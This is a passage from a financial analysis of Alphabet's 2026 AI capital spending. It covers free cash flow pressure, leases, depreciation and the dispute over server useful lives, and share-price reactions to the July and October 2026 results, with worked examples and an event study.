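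The "other assets" line used more cash than inventory did. It can include advance payments to suppliers, which would connect it to the AI build-out, but it also covers many other things, so it is hard to say how much of the $30.5 billion of extra working capital will turn back into cash.

### What the July spending range implied

Alphabet spent $80.6 billion on capex in the first half of 2026. To reach its new full-year range of $195–205 billion, it had to spend another $114–124 billion in the second half, or $57–62 billion a quarter. It had never generated that much operating cash in a quarter. The highest figure since at least 2021 was $52.4 billion, in the fourth quarter of 2025.

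In July, a recovery in free cash flow was still possible. Alphabet's operating cash flow had grown by 33% in the first half of the year. In the second half, it needed to grow by 13% from the previous year's $100.8 billion to cover the low end of the implied capital spending, or by 23% to cover the high end. But on Alphabet's July call, Ashkenazi said that free cash flow would "remain under pressure", and Morningstar expected it to stay negative in the coming quarters. Both forecasts proved right in the third quarter, when operating cash flow fell by 13%.

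After the third quarter, $63–73 billion of capex remained for the fourth. For free cash flow to break even in the fourth quarter, operating cash flow would have to be at least 20% above its previous record at the bottom of that range and 39% above it at the top. If operating cash flow only equals the $52.4 billion of a year earlier, free cash flow will be minus $11–21 billion for the quarter and minus $15–25 billion for 2026, compared with plus $73.3 billion in 2025. If operating cash flow stays at the third-quarter level of $42.3 billion, free cash flow for 2026 will be minus $26–36 billion.

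Alphabet confirmed the range on 28 October, with two months of the year left, and Ashkenazi promised more detail on capex with the fourth-quarter results. To reach the bottom of the range, Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion in the fourth quarter, 23% more than in the third. That looks achievable, since capex grew by 28%, 26% and 14% in the first three quarters. Reaching the top would take growth of 42%, faster than in any of those quarters.

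Payment dates could also decide whether Alphabet's free cash flow for 2026 is positive or negative. The cash-flow statement includes equipment in capex when Alphabet pays for it, which can be weeks or months after delivery. At the end of June, Alphabet had received $29.1 billion of property and equipment that it had not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier. If it paid a few billion dollars of these bills in January instead of December, its 2026 capex would be lower and its free cash flow higher, with the same number of servers.

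Free cash flow has looked better than the pace of construction would suggest because Alphabet has not yet paid some of its equipment bills. It paid $132.4 billion in capex in the 12 months to June, but the amount it owed for equipment grew by another $18.5 billion.

### What free cash flow cannot show

Companies deduct the full price of new equipment from free cash flow up front, so the figure doesn't show whether the investment is good or bad. Suppose two companies each generate $40 billion of operating cash and spend $50 billion on servers, so both report free cash flow of minus $10 billion that year. The first rents out all of its servers and earns an extra $15 billion a year from them, or $90 billion over their six-year life. The second finds customers for only a third of its servers and earns an extra $5 billion a year, or $30 billion over six years, which is $20 billion less than the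 servers cost.

Alphabet could make free cash flow positive immediately by building less, so a positive figure would not be conclusive either. If third-quarter capex had been the same as a year earlier, free cash flow would have been positive $18.3 billion. But cloud customers might then have bought capacity elsewhere, and the cost of losing them would have appeared only later.

Some of this spending may not be optional. Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at Saxo Markets, told Reuters that investors would increasingly ask how much cash technology companies must reinvest "simply to remain competitive". If Alphabet has to keep buying new chips to hold its position in search and AI models, some of its capex is closer to a running cost than to an investment in growth. Free cash flow deducts both kinds of spending alike. Depreciation is a rough measure of the cost of replacing worn-out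 equipment. Third-quarter operating cash flow exceeded depreciation by $33.9 billion, but depreciation will rise as the new data centres come into use.

Renting can also make free cash flow look better. A data centre that Alphabet builds for $10 billion reduces free cash flow by $10 billion during construction, while one that it rents for $1 billion a year reduces it by only $1 billion in the first year. Under some long leases, which accountants treat much like purchases on credit, most of the rent counts as debt repayment, which free cash flow excludes. These repayments came to only $0.8 billion in the first half of 2026, so the distortion has been small so far.

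Alphabet's lease payments may grow because it has signed many leases that have not started. Future payments on these leases totalled $85.2 billion in June. By September they totalled $130.5 billion, including energy leases, according to Rijo's account of the next quarterly filing. The June filing also lists a short-term lease of about $5.8 billion that was due to begin in the third quarter. It does not name the other party, but $5.8 billion would pay for just over six months of SpaceX's data centres at the reported price of $920 million a month. That is about the length of the short deals that Pichai defended in July.

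Free cash flow also excludes money that Alphabet invests in its own customers. Suppose Alphabet invests $5 billion in an AI developer, which then spends it all on Google Cloud. The investment is not subtracted because it counts as a purchase of securities, but the developer's payments raise operating cash flow. Free cash flow therefore rises by $5 billion, before the cost of providing the computing, even though Alphabet only got its own money back.

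Alphabet bought $22.1 billion of unlisted securities in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.3 billion a year earlier. Roytburg reported that Alphabet had invested $13.3 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $30 billion more, while Anthropic had agreed to buy at least five gigawatts of computing capacity from Google Cloud. Some of the cash that Alphabet counts as coming from customers may therefore have started out as its own investment. This can't be assumed of all Anthropic's payments, because Anthropic's own revenue covered nearly all of its operating costs in the third quarter.

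Share-based pay has a similar effect. It doesn't reduce operating cash flow, because Alphabet uses no cash when it grants the shares, but it reduces existing shareholders' ownership stake. In the 12 months to September, Alphabet's share-based pay was about $30 billion, more than its free cash flow of $19.7 billion. If share-based pay is treated as a normal wage cost, free cash flow was already negative over those 12 months.

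Alphabet's long-term purchase commitments make it harder for the company to restore its free cash flow by cutting spending if demand for computing is weaker than it expects. These commitments, mostly for chips and other equipment, rose from $707.0 billion in June to $924.4 billion in September, which is about five years of operating cash flow at the recent rate. Alphabet expects most of the supply agreements to run through 2030. They cover parts for the TPU systems it sells as well as for its own data centres, so not all of the money will become capex.

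## How the spending becomes depreciation

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion and its depreciation was $8.4 billion, so Alphabet has yet to deduct most of the cost of the AI build-out from its profit. How fast it does so depends on when the equipment enters service and how long the company assumes it will last. Investors have argued about the assumed lifespan since late 2025.

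### How the yearly charge works

Alphabet uses the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year:

yearly depreciation = (cost − residual value) ÷ useful life

Residual value is what the company expects to get for an asset after it stops using it. If Alphabet expected to sell a $50,000 server for $2,000 after six years, it would record depreciation of $8,000 a year. The examples below assume a residual value of zero.

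In its 2025 annual report, Alphabet gives servers and network equipment a useful life of generally six years, and data centres and offices a useful life of seven to 40 years. It does not depreciate land.

Suppose Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026, the middle of its range, and 60% of that goes to servers, as in the second quarter. Servers would then account for $120 billion and everything else for $80 billion. For simplicity, the table spreads the $80 billion over 20 years.

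| Assumed life of servers | Yearly charge for servers | Yearly charge for other assets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $20 billion | $4 billion | $24 billion |
| 5 years | $24 billion | $4 billion | $28 billion |
| 4 years | $30 billion | $4 billion | $34 billion |
| 3 years | $40 billion | $4 billion | $44 billion |

The simplification probably makes the charge a little too low, because the $80 billion includes network equipment with a six-year life. If network equipment came to $20 billion, the total in the top row would be about $26 billion. The charge depends far more on the life of the servers than on the life of the buildings. Cutting the servers' life from six years to four adds $10 billion a year, while extending the life of the other assets from 20 years to 30 reduces the annual charge by only $1.3 billion.

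### Why most of the charge comes after 2026

Depreciation starts when an asset is ready for use. According to Alphabet's second-quarter filing, that can be months to years after the company buys it. To open a data centre, Alphabet buys land, puts up buildings, connects power and then installs servers.

Until then, the cost sits in the accounts as "assets not yet in service" and does not affect profit. These assets grew from $78.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $122.8 billion in June 2026, or 38% of the net value of all Alphabet's property and equipment. With the same mix of servers and buildings as in the example, they would add almost $15 billion a year to depreciation once in service. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because buildings take longer to finish than servers take to install and so likely make up a larger share than in the example.

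Little of the charge would fall in 2026 even if no construction were needed. Alphabet's spending has risen every quarter this year, and it would have to spend about $68 billion in the fourth quarter to reach $200 billion. If everything started work at the end of the quarter in which Alphabet paid for it, the first quarter's purchases would depreciate for nine months of 2026, the second's for six, the third's for three, and the fourth's not at all. The charge for 2026 would be about $7.4 billion, less than a third of the full-year $24 billion. Construction delays make it lower, although some servers start work before Alphabet has paid for them.

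Some of Alphabet's interest costs also reduce profit only as assets depreciate, because the company adds them to the cost of the assets it is building. It added $363 million of interest in the second quarter.

### What Alphabet has reported

Depreciation has grown quickly, but capital spending has grown much faster.

| Period | Capex | Depreciation | Capex for each $1 of depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
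| 2022 | $31.5 billion | $13.5 billion | $2.30 |
| 2023 | $32.3 billion | $11.9 billion | $2.70 |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | $15.3 billion | $3.40 |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | $21.1 billion | $4.30 |
| 12 months to September 2026 | $159.8 billion | $28.0 billion | $5.70 |

In February 2026 Ashkenazi said that depreciation would grow faster in 2026 than the 38% of the year before. It did in the first half, rising 43% to $13.6 billion. Probably $6.8 billion to $7.5 billion of that came in the second quarter, because quarterly depreciation was about $6.0 billion at the end of 2025 and has risen since. For the third quarter, Rijo reported $8.37 billion, up 49% from a year earlier, while capital spending rose 114%. Depreciation in the first nine months of 2026 exceeded the total for all of 2025.

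On Alphabet's July call, Ashkenazi warned that the investment would keep putting pressure on profit through higher depreciation and data centre running costs such as energy. Alphabet's operating margin in the third quarter was 31.8%, up from 30.5% a year earlier, but the earlier quarter included a $3.5 billion European antitrust fine. Excluding the fine, the margin fell by about two percentage points, from 33.9%. Depreciation rose from 5.5% of revenue to 6.6%, which explains roughly half of the fall.

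Alphabet's operating margin fell from 36.1% in the first quarter to 34.0% in the second. *Alphabet Inc*, the August analysis of the company's filings, connects the drop with rising depreciation, which can account for perhaps 0.8 points of it. A $1.5 billion charge for damages that a Swedish court awarded to the shopping site PriceRunner accounts for more, about 1.3 points.

Some of the extra depreciation comes from equipment used for research rather than for serving customers and users, which earns nothing directly. Alphabet counted $1.1 billion of the $4.1 billion increase in the first half of 2026, a little over a quarter, as research and development. Starting with its 2027 annual report, Alphabet will have to show how much depreciation each of its main expense lines contains, under a new accounting rule.

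Alphabet's depreciation would rise from a third-quarter rate of $33 billion a year to roughly $55 billion once everything it had bought by December 2026 was in use. Depreciation was running at about $24 billion a year at the end of 2025. The assets then waiting to enter service would add about $9 billion at the rates in the example, and the 2026 spending would add another $24 billion. Old servers reaching the end of their six years would reduce the total by a few billion. Alphabet would therefore need more than $20 billion a year of extra profit before depreciation to keep its operating income level, not counting depreciation on anything it buys in 2027.

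The timing of depreciation is harder to forecast than the amount. *Alphabet Inc* forecast depreciation of $36–42 billion for 2026, depending on the scenario. Even $36 billion would require a charge of about $14 billion in the fourth quarter, 68% more than in the third. The forecast seems to have started the charges too soon, an easy mistake when so much of the spending is on assets still under construction.

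### The dispute over how long AI chips last

Until 2021, Alphabet assumed that its servers would last three years. It then raised the assumption to four years, and in 2023 to the current six. The 2023 change explains why depreciation fell 11% that year in the table above, even though Alphabet spent slightly more than the year before and owned more equipment. Alphabet estimated that the change reduced depreciation by $3.9 billion. Without it, depreciation would have risen by about 18%.

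Other large technology companies also lengthened the assumed lives of their servers in the same period. In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor best known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, argued on X that the hyperscalers were overstating profit by spreading the cost of AI equipment over too many years, given its product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by a total of $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. By 2028, he wrote, this would inflate Oracle's profit by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%.

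Burry called this kind of accounting one of the more common frauds of the modern era. That goes too far for Alphabet, which publishes its useful lives and announced both changes, so any investor can recalculate its depreciation using a shorter life. A better version of his argument is that six years is a bad estimate for AI chips. Most of the experience behind that estimate comes from ordinary servers, whose replacements improved more slowly.

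Nvidia can release a faster chip every year or two without making the old ones useless, because a cloud company can move them from training new models to running finished ones, or to customers who care more about price than speed. How much the older chips are still worth depends on what those customers will pay.

In late 2025 Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, said that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still 100% utilised. This is good evidence that the chips do not wear out within six years and that Google still has uses for them. It is weaker evidence about the fleet as a whole, because Vahdat was describing the chips still installed and did not say how many others of the same age Google had retired.

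Alphabet was also spending far less when it built those old TPUs. It spent $223 billion on capex between January 2025 and September 2026, compared with $141 billion in the previous four years. Most of the equipment whose useful life is in dispute is less than two years old, so nobody has yet seen how it ages.

Amazon, by contrast, cut the estimated useful life of some of its servers and network equipment to five years in January 2025, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. It had raised its estimate for servers from five years to six in 2024. It expected the cut to reduce operating income by $0.7 billion in 2025. Amazon's decision deserves weight because it runs the largest cloud business and has plenty of data on how its servers age. But also in January 2025, Meta raised its estimate for servers to five and a half years.

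These choices make the companies' profits harder to compare. If each bought the $120 billion of servers in the example, yearly depreciation would be $20 billion with Alphabet's six-year useful life, almost $22 billion with Meta's five and a half years, and $24 billion with Amazon's five.

*Alphabet Inc* found that neither executives nor analysts brought up the useful lives of the company's servers on any of its five earnings calls from July 2025 to July 2026.

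### A working chip can still lose its value

Much of the argument between Burry and his critics comes from mixing up two ways a chip's life can end. It can break down, or it can keep working but earn too little to justify its place in the data centre. When defenders of the longer lives said that old chips were still busy, Burry replied that a machine can be in use without being very profitable.

In an example with invented numbers, a data centre has a fixed supply of electricity and is full of old chips that earn $400 million a year after running costs. New chips using the same electricity would earn $1.2 billion a year and cost $3 billion, or $500 million a year over six years. They would make $700 million a year after depreciation, which is more than the old chips earn, so the owner should replace the old chips even though they still work perfectly.

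An owner who cannot get new chips, or who has electricity to spare, should keep running the old ones. Alphabet has said for more than a year that it is short of computing capacity, and in a shortage almost any working chip gets used. We would therefore expect old TPUs to be fully used in 2025 and 2026, whether or not they would be worth running in a normal market.

Rental prices are more informative, because they show what customers will pay for an older chip. They have moved in both directions. In June 2025 Amazon cut its standard price for renting Nvidia's H100, a chip on sale since 2022, by about 44%. In November 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said it had found a new customer for a batch of H100s after the first contract ended, at a price within 5% of the original. In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserving the H200, a slightly newer chip, by about 15%.

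The 2025 price cut is the kind of loss Burry had in mind, but the later evidence supports the companies. CoreWeave depends on old chips holding their value, and its example is a single batch that it chose itself. But Amazon's price rise also suggests that the shortage had stopped rents from falling. Neither shows what a four-year-old chip will earn when supply catches up with demand.

Resale prices would be a more direct test, since the buyer of a used chip pays for all the years it has left. But most sales of used AI servers are private, and dealers' asking prices do not show what buyers paid. Google's TPUs have no public second-hand market, so investors have to judge them by Nvidia's chips.

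Falling rents can also make early profits look better than they are, even when the assumed life is exactly right. Suppose a rack of chips costs $2.4 million and lasts six years, so yearly depreciation is $400,000. The rack earns $1 million after running costs in its first year, and that income then falls by 20% a year.

| Year | Income after running costs | Depreciation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
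| 1 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 2 | $800,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 3 | $640,000 | $400,000 | $240,000 |
| 4 | $512,000 | $400,000 | $112,000 |
| 5 | $410,000 | $400,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 | $328,000 | $400,000 | −$72,000 |

The rack is still worth running in its sixth year because it brings in more cash than it costs to operate. But it earns about two-thirds of its income in the first three years, while Alphabet would record only half of its price as depreciation over that time. Because most of Alphabet's equipment is new, the company would look more profitable now than when that equipment is older. If the shortage keeps rents steady, this effect disappears.

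### When the assumed life matters to investors

Changing the assumed life of the servers changes when their cost reduces profit, but not how much Alphabet paid for them. With a six-year life, the $120 billion of servers reduces profit by $20 billion a year for six years. With a four-year life, it reduces profit by $30 billion a year for four years. The longer life therefore moves $40 billion of cost from the first four years to the fifth and sixth. Alphabet's tax bill stays the same because tax law sets its own schedule for deducting the cost of equipment.

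The difference grows when a company keeps buying. The next table assumes that Alphabet spends $200 billion every year, in the same proportions as before, and that everything goes into service as soon as it is bought.

| Year | Depreciation, six-year servers | Depreciation, four-year servers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24 billion | $34 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | $48 billion | $68 billion | $20 billion |
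| 3 | $72 billion | $102 billion | $30 billion |
| 4 | $96 billion | $136 billion | $40 billion |
| 5 | $120 billion | $140 billion | $20 billion |
| 6 | $144 billion | $144 billion | $0 |

By the sixth year, the company charges $120 billion a year for servers under either assumption. The longer life keeps profit higher while spending is growing, and Ashkenazi expects Alphabet's capex to rise significantly again in 2027. If Alphabet later cut its spending sharply, the longer life would make profit lower, because charges for old servers would continue for two more years.

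For now, faster depreciation would reduce Alphabet's profit only modestly. In June the company had about $148 billion of servers and network equipment in service, at original cost. Depreciating all of it over four years instead of six would add at most $12 billion a year to expenses, or about 8% of annualized third-quarter operating income. The actual increase would be smaller because some of the equipment is more than four years old and would already be fully depreciated. Burry's criticism is more serious for companies that own little besides AI servers or have thinner profits.

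Shorter asset lives could become a larger problem for Alphabet by 2028. *Alphabet Inc* estimates that cutting the life of new AI infrastructure from 12 years to six would reduce that year's earnings per share by $3.07, or 19%, with sales and other costs unchanged. These lives are averages that include buildings. In the $200 billion example, the average is just over eight years under Alphabet's current policy of six-year servers, and about six years with four-year servers. Moving to four-year servers would therefore reduce earnings per share by about 11%, a little over half the paper's estimate. That is still a large effect for investors who value the shares as a multiple of earnings.

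Depreciation also rises suddenly when a company finds that it has assumed too long a life for its equipment. Suppose that after two years Alphabet decided its $120 billion of servers would last only four years in total. It would have charged $40 billion and would charge the other $80 billion over the next two years, at $40 billion a year instead of $20 billion. Alphabet says in the risk factors of its annual report that advances in technology, or the way its equipment performs, could change the lives it assumes.

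A fall in the value of the chips would not necessarily force Alphabet to recognise a loss sooner. Under its accounting rules, Alphabet writes equipment down only if the total future cash it expects from a group of assets, with no discount for cash received later, is less than their book value. For example, servers with a book value of $80 billion might be expected to bring in $22.5 billion a year for four years. Alphabet would record no loss because the total is $90 billion, even though a buyer seeking a 10% yearly return would pay only about $71 billion for them. Servers that share their work with the rest of a large, profitable fleet are even less likely to fail the test.

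How long the equipment is actually worth keeping matters much more than the life Alphabet assumes in its accounts, because it determines how often Alphabet has to replace the equipment. Keeping a $120 billion fleet of servers up to date costs $20 billion a year if each server is worth keeping for six years, and $30 billion a year if it is worth keeping for four. Alphabet would have to spend that extra $10 billion in cash whatever life it used in its accounts.

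## How the share price responded

Depreciation will spread the cost of the new data centres over years of Alphabet's profits, but the share price reacts to news within minutes because it reflects what investors think the company's future cash is worth today. Alphabet's shares fell on 23 July 2026, probably in part because investors expected the extra spending to earn too little. Alphabet published a lot of other news with the plan, which may also have affected the price.

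### The fall on 23 July

Prices here are for Alphabet's Class A shares unless stated; its other listed shares, Class C, trade at nearly the same price. The shares closed at $342.09 on 22 July, according to Sina Finance's *Alphabet再度上调资本支出指引 加速布局AI数据中心* (2026), and Alphabet published its results after the close. That evening Sina Finance reported a fall of 4%, and SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026) reported a fall of just over 2%. Shortly before the market opened the next day, BNN Bloomberg reported a fall of 5%. These figures are rough because few people trade at those hours.

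The shares kept falling once normal trading began. They closed at $317.69, down 7.13%, on about twice the usual trading volume, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, July 23* (2026). It was the stock's worst day in more than a year.

Shares in two companies that rent out computing power rose, unlike Alphabet's. CoreWeave gained 4% and Nebius 5% on the evening of the results, after Ashkenazi said Alphabet would rent more capacity. Investors apparently believed that Alphabet needed the computing power and would pay for it, but were less sure that its shareholders would profit.

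Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026) reported in *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* that an index of chipmakers' shares had doubled in the first half of the year but lost 17% in July. This suggests that money was not simply moving from the companies that buy AI equipment to those that supply it.

### Taking out the market's own movement

Alphabet's shares would probably have fallen on 23 July even without its results, because most of the market did. Economists deal with this problem by using an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return it would normally have had, given what the market did:

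expected return = beta × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Beta measures how strongly a share usually moves with the market. Alphabet's is 1.21, according to Stock Analysis' *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL)*, so when the market falls 1%, Alphabet typically falls 1.21%. (The full formula adds a small constant for the share's average drift, which hardly matters over one day.)

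The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.21% on 23 July. Alphabet's expected return was therefore about −1.5%, and its abnormal return was about −5.7% (−7.1% minus −1.5%). FN2's *Alphabet Q2 2026* gives the same figure by a simpler method, subtracting the return of an S&P 500 fund without using beta.

A fall of that size is well outside Alphabet's normal range. In Stock Alarm's daily prices for 20 January to 17 April 2026, the standard deviation of Alphabet's daily return, a measure of its typical movement, was about 1.8%, and the largest one-day fall was 3.8%.

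Comparing Alphabet with the S&P 500 somewhat understates its abnormal fall, because Alphabet is part of the index and its own fall pulled the index down. If Alphabet made up 5% of the index, the other companies fell 0.9% on average, and Alphabet's abnormal return measured against them was about −6.0%.

*US stocks plunge as Alphabet, Tesla shares tumble, oil prices rise* (闫, 2026) reports that two similar companies, Amazon and Meta, fell 4.57% and 3.36%. Alphabet fell only about three percentage points more than their average. But Amazon and Meta probably fell partly because of Alphabet's announcement, since investors expected them to raise their spending too. This comparison therefore probably understates the announcement's effect on Alphabet's share price.

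Technology shares faced other bad news that day. Tesla fell 14.5% after weak results and a warning of heavy capital spending. Brent crude oil rose above $100 a barrel, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 4.7%, its highest since January 2025. Higher yields tend to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, and beta captures this only on average. A fair estimate of the fall specific to Alphabet is between 3% and 6%.

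### A loss 20 times the extra spending

Alphabet has about 12.23 billion shares, including an unlisted class. The fall of $24.40 a share reduced its market value by about $298 billion, from $4.18 trillion to $3.89 trillion. The abnormal fall of 5.7% accounts for about $237 billion of that.

If Alphabet spent the extra $15 billion on equipment that earned nothing, shareholders would lose about $1.23 a share, or 0.4% of the share price. The abnormal loss was 16 times that amount and the total loss was 20 times, so investors cannot have been reacting to the extra $15 billion alone.

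Investors may have been reacting to what the increase implied about spending in 2027 and later years. If they expected Alphabet to lose a third of every extra dollar it spent, a $237 billion fall in market value would be justified only if they also expected about $710 billion of extra spending, or more than three and a half years of spending at the 2026 rate. Some investors may believe that, but it is a lot to infer from one quarter's results.

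A small change in expectations about the whole business could have the same effect. In a simple model, a company is worth its next year's free cash flow divided by the difference between the return investors require and the rate at which the cash will grow:

value = next year's cash ÷ (required return − growth rate)

A company that will generate $125 billion of free cash flow next year, with a required return of 8% and growth of 5% a year, is worth about $4.2 trillion, close to Alphabet's value before the results. If investors lower their growth forecast from 5% to 4.8%, the value falls by about 6%. Raising the required return from 8% to 8.2% has the same effect. Real forecasts are more complicated, and Alphabet's free cash flow is currently negative, but the model shows how sensitive the price is to small changes in investors' expectations for the distant future.

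### The other news in the July results

Alphabet reported both good and bad news on 22 July. The table compares its July and October results with analysts' consensus forecasts. Earnings per share exclude gains and losses on Alphabet's stakes in other companies.

| | July: result | July: consensus | Difference | October: result | October: consensus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $119.8 billion | $116.9 billion | +2.5% | $127.6 billion | $128.2 billion | −0.5% |
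| Cloud revenue | $24.8 billion | $22.5 billion | +10% | $30.7 billion | $28.7 billion | +7% |
| Search revenue | $63.3 billion | $63.4 billion | −0.2% | $63.4 billion | $65.0 billion | −2.5% |
| Earnings per share | $2.85 | $2.89 | −1.4% | $2.67 | $3.02 | −12% |

Search revenue and earnings per share were only slightly below consensus in July. Automated services disagreed on whether earnings had disappointed. FN2 compared the headline figure of $9.11, which includes the large gain on Alphabet's shareholdings, with a forecast of $2.87 and called it a massive beat.

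Ashkenazi also warned that Search's growth rate would be harder to sustain in the third quarter because growth had picked up a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative, and Google had reportedly delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, which Pichai said was still in testing.

News of the Gemini delay came out earlier in July, so the share price should already have reflected it. According to FN2's records, Class C shares fell about 8% in under a week, from $370.21 on 16 July to $341.91 just before the results. The delay may have contributed to that fall, but it can explain the fall on 23 July only to the extent that investors learned something new about it from the call.

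One day's return cannot show how much each of half a dozen causes contributed. Strong cloud sales may have added 3% to the price while the spending plan and negative cash flow took away 9%, or the sales may have added nothing while the other two took away 6%. Either way, the shares would have closed about 6% lower. Minute-by-minute prices can help separate the effects when a company releases its news in stages, but Alphabet published most of its results at once, and investors were still working through them the next day.

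### The reaction to other spending plans

Alphabet's capital spending has been rising since 2025, and its shares have reacted very differently from one announcement to the next.

| Results | Change to the capex plan | Shares the next day |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2025 plan raised by $10 billion | Small rise |
| February 2026 | First 2026 plan, $175–185 billion | −0.5% |
| April 2026 | 2026 plan raised by $5 billion | About +10% |
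| July 2026 | 2026 plan raised by $15 billion | −7.1% |
| October 2026 | 2026 plan unchanged | −12.6% |

The February plan surprised analysts far more than the July increase did, yet the shares closed only 0.5% lower. They had been down as much as 8% earlier in the day, according to Stock Alarm's prices.

The recovery did not last. The shares fell another 2.5% the following day, and by 13 February they were 8% below their price before the results. Investors' reaction to the plan therefore looks mild over one day but strongly negative over seven. A longer window gives investors more time to assess the plan, but more unrelated news also affects the price.

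Alphabet's shares rose about 10% in April, according to Particle.news' *Alphabet Lifts 2026 AI Capex to $180–$190 Billion*, while Meta's and Microsoft's fell after their own results. The $5 billion increase in planned spending was for the Intersect purchase, and investors seemed willing to accept it given how fast Alphabet's cloud sales were growing. By July, cloud sales were growing even faster, but free cash flow had turned negative.

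Expectations had also risen in between, so the results had to be better to support the share price. According to StatMuse, the shares gained 34% in April alone. They reached a record of about $409 in May and, despite then falling 16%, were still 9% higher on 22 July than at the start of the year.

Investors' attitude to capital spending may have changed across the industry. Jason Lemire, an investment manager quoted by Wittenstein and Vlastelica, said more spending used to please investors, but "now it is the less the better". By late July, Microsoft's shares were down 21% for the year and Meta's almost 10%, while Amazon's were roughly flat. Apple, which has avoided large AI investments, was up 23%.

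Five companies are too few to prove the point, and Microsoft's investors were also worried that it was falling behind in AI. Apple's low spending did not protect its shares for long. They fell after its late-July results because of a weak sales forecast and rising memory prices, according to AlphaSense. AlphaSense also reported that Meta had raised the bottom of its capital spending range by $5 billion, to $130 billion.

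The October announcements fit Lemire's view better. Meta raised the top of its capital spending range to $145 billion and reported negative free cash flow, and its shares fell almost 7% the next day, as Eastmoney reported. On 28 October, Oracle told investors that its capital spending would peak within the next few years and that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of its 2028 financial year. Its shares rose more than 12%.

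### Search and the record fall in October

Alphabet's shares recovered from the July fall by mid-August. FN2 lists Class C shares at $343.94 on 14 August, slightly above their price before the results. Alphabet's shares then fell again, and Class A shares closed at about $325 on 28 October, 5% below their 22 July level. The S&P 500 rose about 3% over the same three months.

That evening Alphabet published its third-quarter results and left the 2026 capex range unchanged. The shares were down more than 11% at one point in late trading. They closed 12.6% lower on 29 October, their worst day since they began trading in 2004, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026).

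Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value. Gerut put the after-hours loss at more than $280 billion, but an 11% fall from $325 on 12.23 billion shares comes to about $437 billion.

This time, the wider market does not explain Alphabet's fall. The S&P 500 fell 0.3%, but four out of five of its companies rose, and the index would have risen without Alphabet. With the usual formula, Alphabet's abnormal return was about −12.2%. If we again assume that Alphabet made up 5% of the index and remove it, the other companies gained 0.3% on average, and Alphabet's abnormal return was about −13%.

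Many investors blamed Search, which brings in half of Alphabet's revenue. Search's growth had slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, below the 15% that analysts expected. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told clients that Google Cloud had performed well and that "the problem is everything else". He described a fear that AI was hurting the search business because people were asking chatbots their questions and seeing fewer advertisements.

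Pichai disputes this, saying that the number of searches, including those by people looking to buy something, was growing faster than at any time in five years. Revenue growth could still slow if Google earns less from each search, either because AI answers leave less room for advertising or because Google is still working out how to sell advertising around them. The slowdown may also partly reflect the comparison with a stronger quarter, which Ashkenazi warned about in July.

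A weaker Search business would also hurt the return on AI spending. Search profits have paid for much of the construction so far. If the servers Alphabet buys for Search only slow its decline, the return will not appear as growth.

The Search shortfall explains only part of the weak earnings. Search revenue was $1.6 billion below consensus, while earnings per share were 35 cents below, or about $4.3 billion across all shares. Even if all the missing Search revenue had been profit, it would have closed less than half of that gap. Higher costs presumably explain much of the rest. Alphabet-level costs, mainly for shared AI research, rose to $7.7 billion from $4.5 billion a year earlier. Some analysts may also have included investment gains in their forecasts, which would make the shortfall look larger than it was.

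Investors often value shares as a multiple of earnings. If the multiple stays the same and earnings are 12% lower than expected, the price falls 12%, which is close to what happened in October. The same calculation for July gives a fall of 1.4%, so the July fall depended much more on changes in investors' expectations for later periods. Free cash flow also disappointed in October, at −$9.1 billion against a consensus of −$2.7 billion.

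In October, Alphabet's shares fell sharply even though the company didn't raise its capex plan for the year. Investors may still have been worried about capex, because Alphabet again said that spending would rise significantly in 2027, and the cost of earlier spending was by then reducing profit.

The shares fell further in November, to as low as $264.22, during a wider sell-off of technology shares. On 24 November they closed at $279.05, according to The Motley Fool Australia. That was 18% below the price just before the July announcement and 32% below the May record. Alphabet's market value had fallen by about $770 billion since 22 July, almost four times its planned capital spending for 2026.

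### Research on capital spending and share prices

Unlike a single company's share price, a study of many companies can isolate the effect of spending announcements, because unrelated news tends to cancel out. The classic study, McConnell and Muscarella's *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1985), covers 658 announcements of company-wide spending plans from 1975 to 1981 and measures each company's return over two days.

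Industrial companies that raised their capital spending plans gained 1.21% on average, compared with 0.19% over a normal two-day period. Those that cut their plans lost 1.52%. For increases made partway through the year, like Alphabet's in July, the average gain was 1.19%. The changes were typically worth between 0.3% and 1% of a company's market value, and Alphabet's $15 billion increase was worth 0.4%.

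More than a third of the industrial companies had published other news on the same day, such as earnings. When McConnell and Muscarella repeated the analysis without them, the average gain from an increase was 1.30%, almost the same as before.

McConnell and Muscarella explained the share price gains with the basic theory of investment. If managers choose only projects that earn more than investors could get elsewhere at similar risk, an unexpected increase in spending means they have found more good projects than investors knew about. The theory also predicts no reaction for public utilities, because regulators set their prices to give them only an ordinary return. They found no clear reaction to the utilities' plans.

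The exception among industrial companies was those that raised their budgets for exploration and development, mostly to search for oil and minerals. Their shares fell 0.55% on average. The period included an oil boom, and investors may have suspected that companies were paying too much to find new reserves. AI spending in 2026 is somewhat similar, since companies are competing for scarce equipment at high prices and cannot be sure what they will get for it. But the comparison is loose, because an oil company does not normally have customers signed up before it drills.

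About 36% of the mid-year increases in the study were not followed by a gain, so a fall like Alphabet's in July does not contradict it. Companies may also prefer to publicise the spending plans they expect investors to like, which would inflate the average gain. Alphabet has less freedom to choose which plans to publicise, since investors now expect a capex forecast with every set of results.

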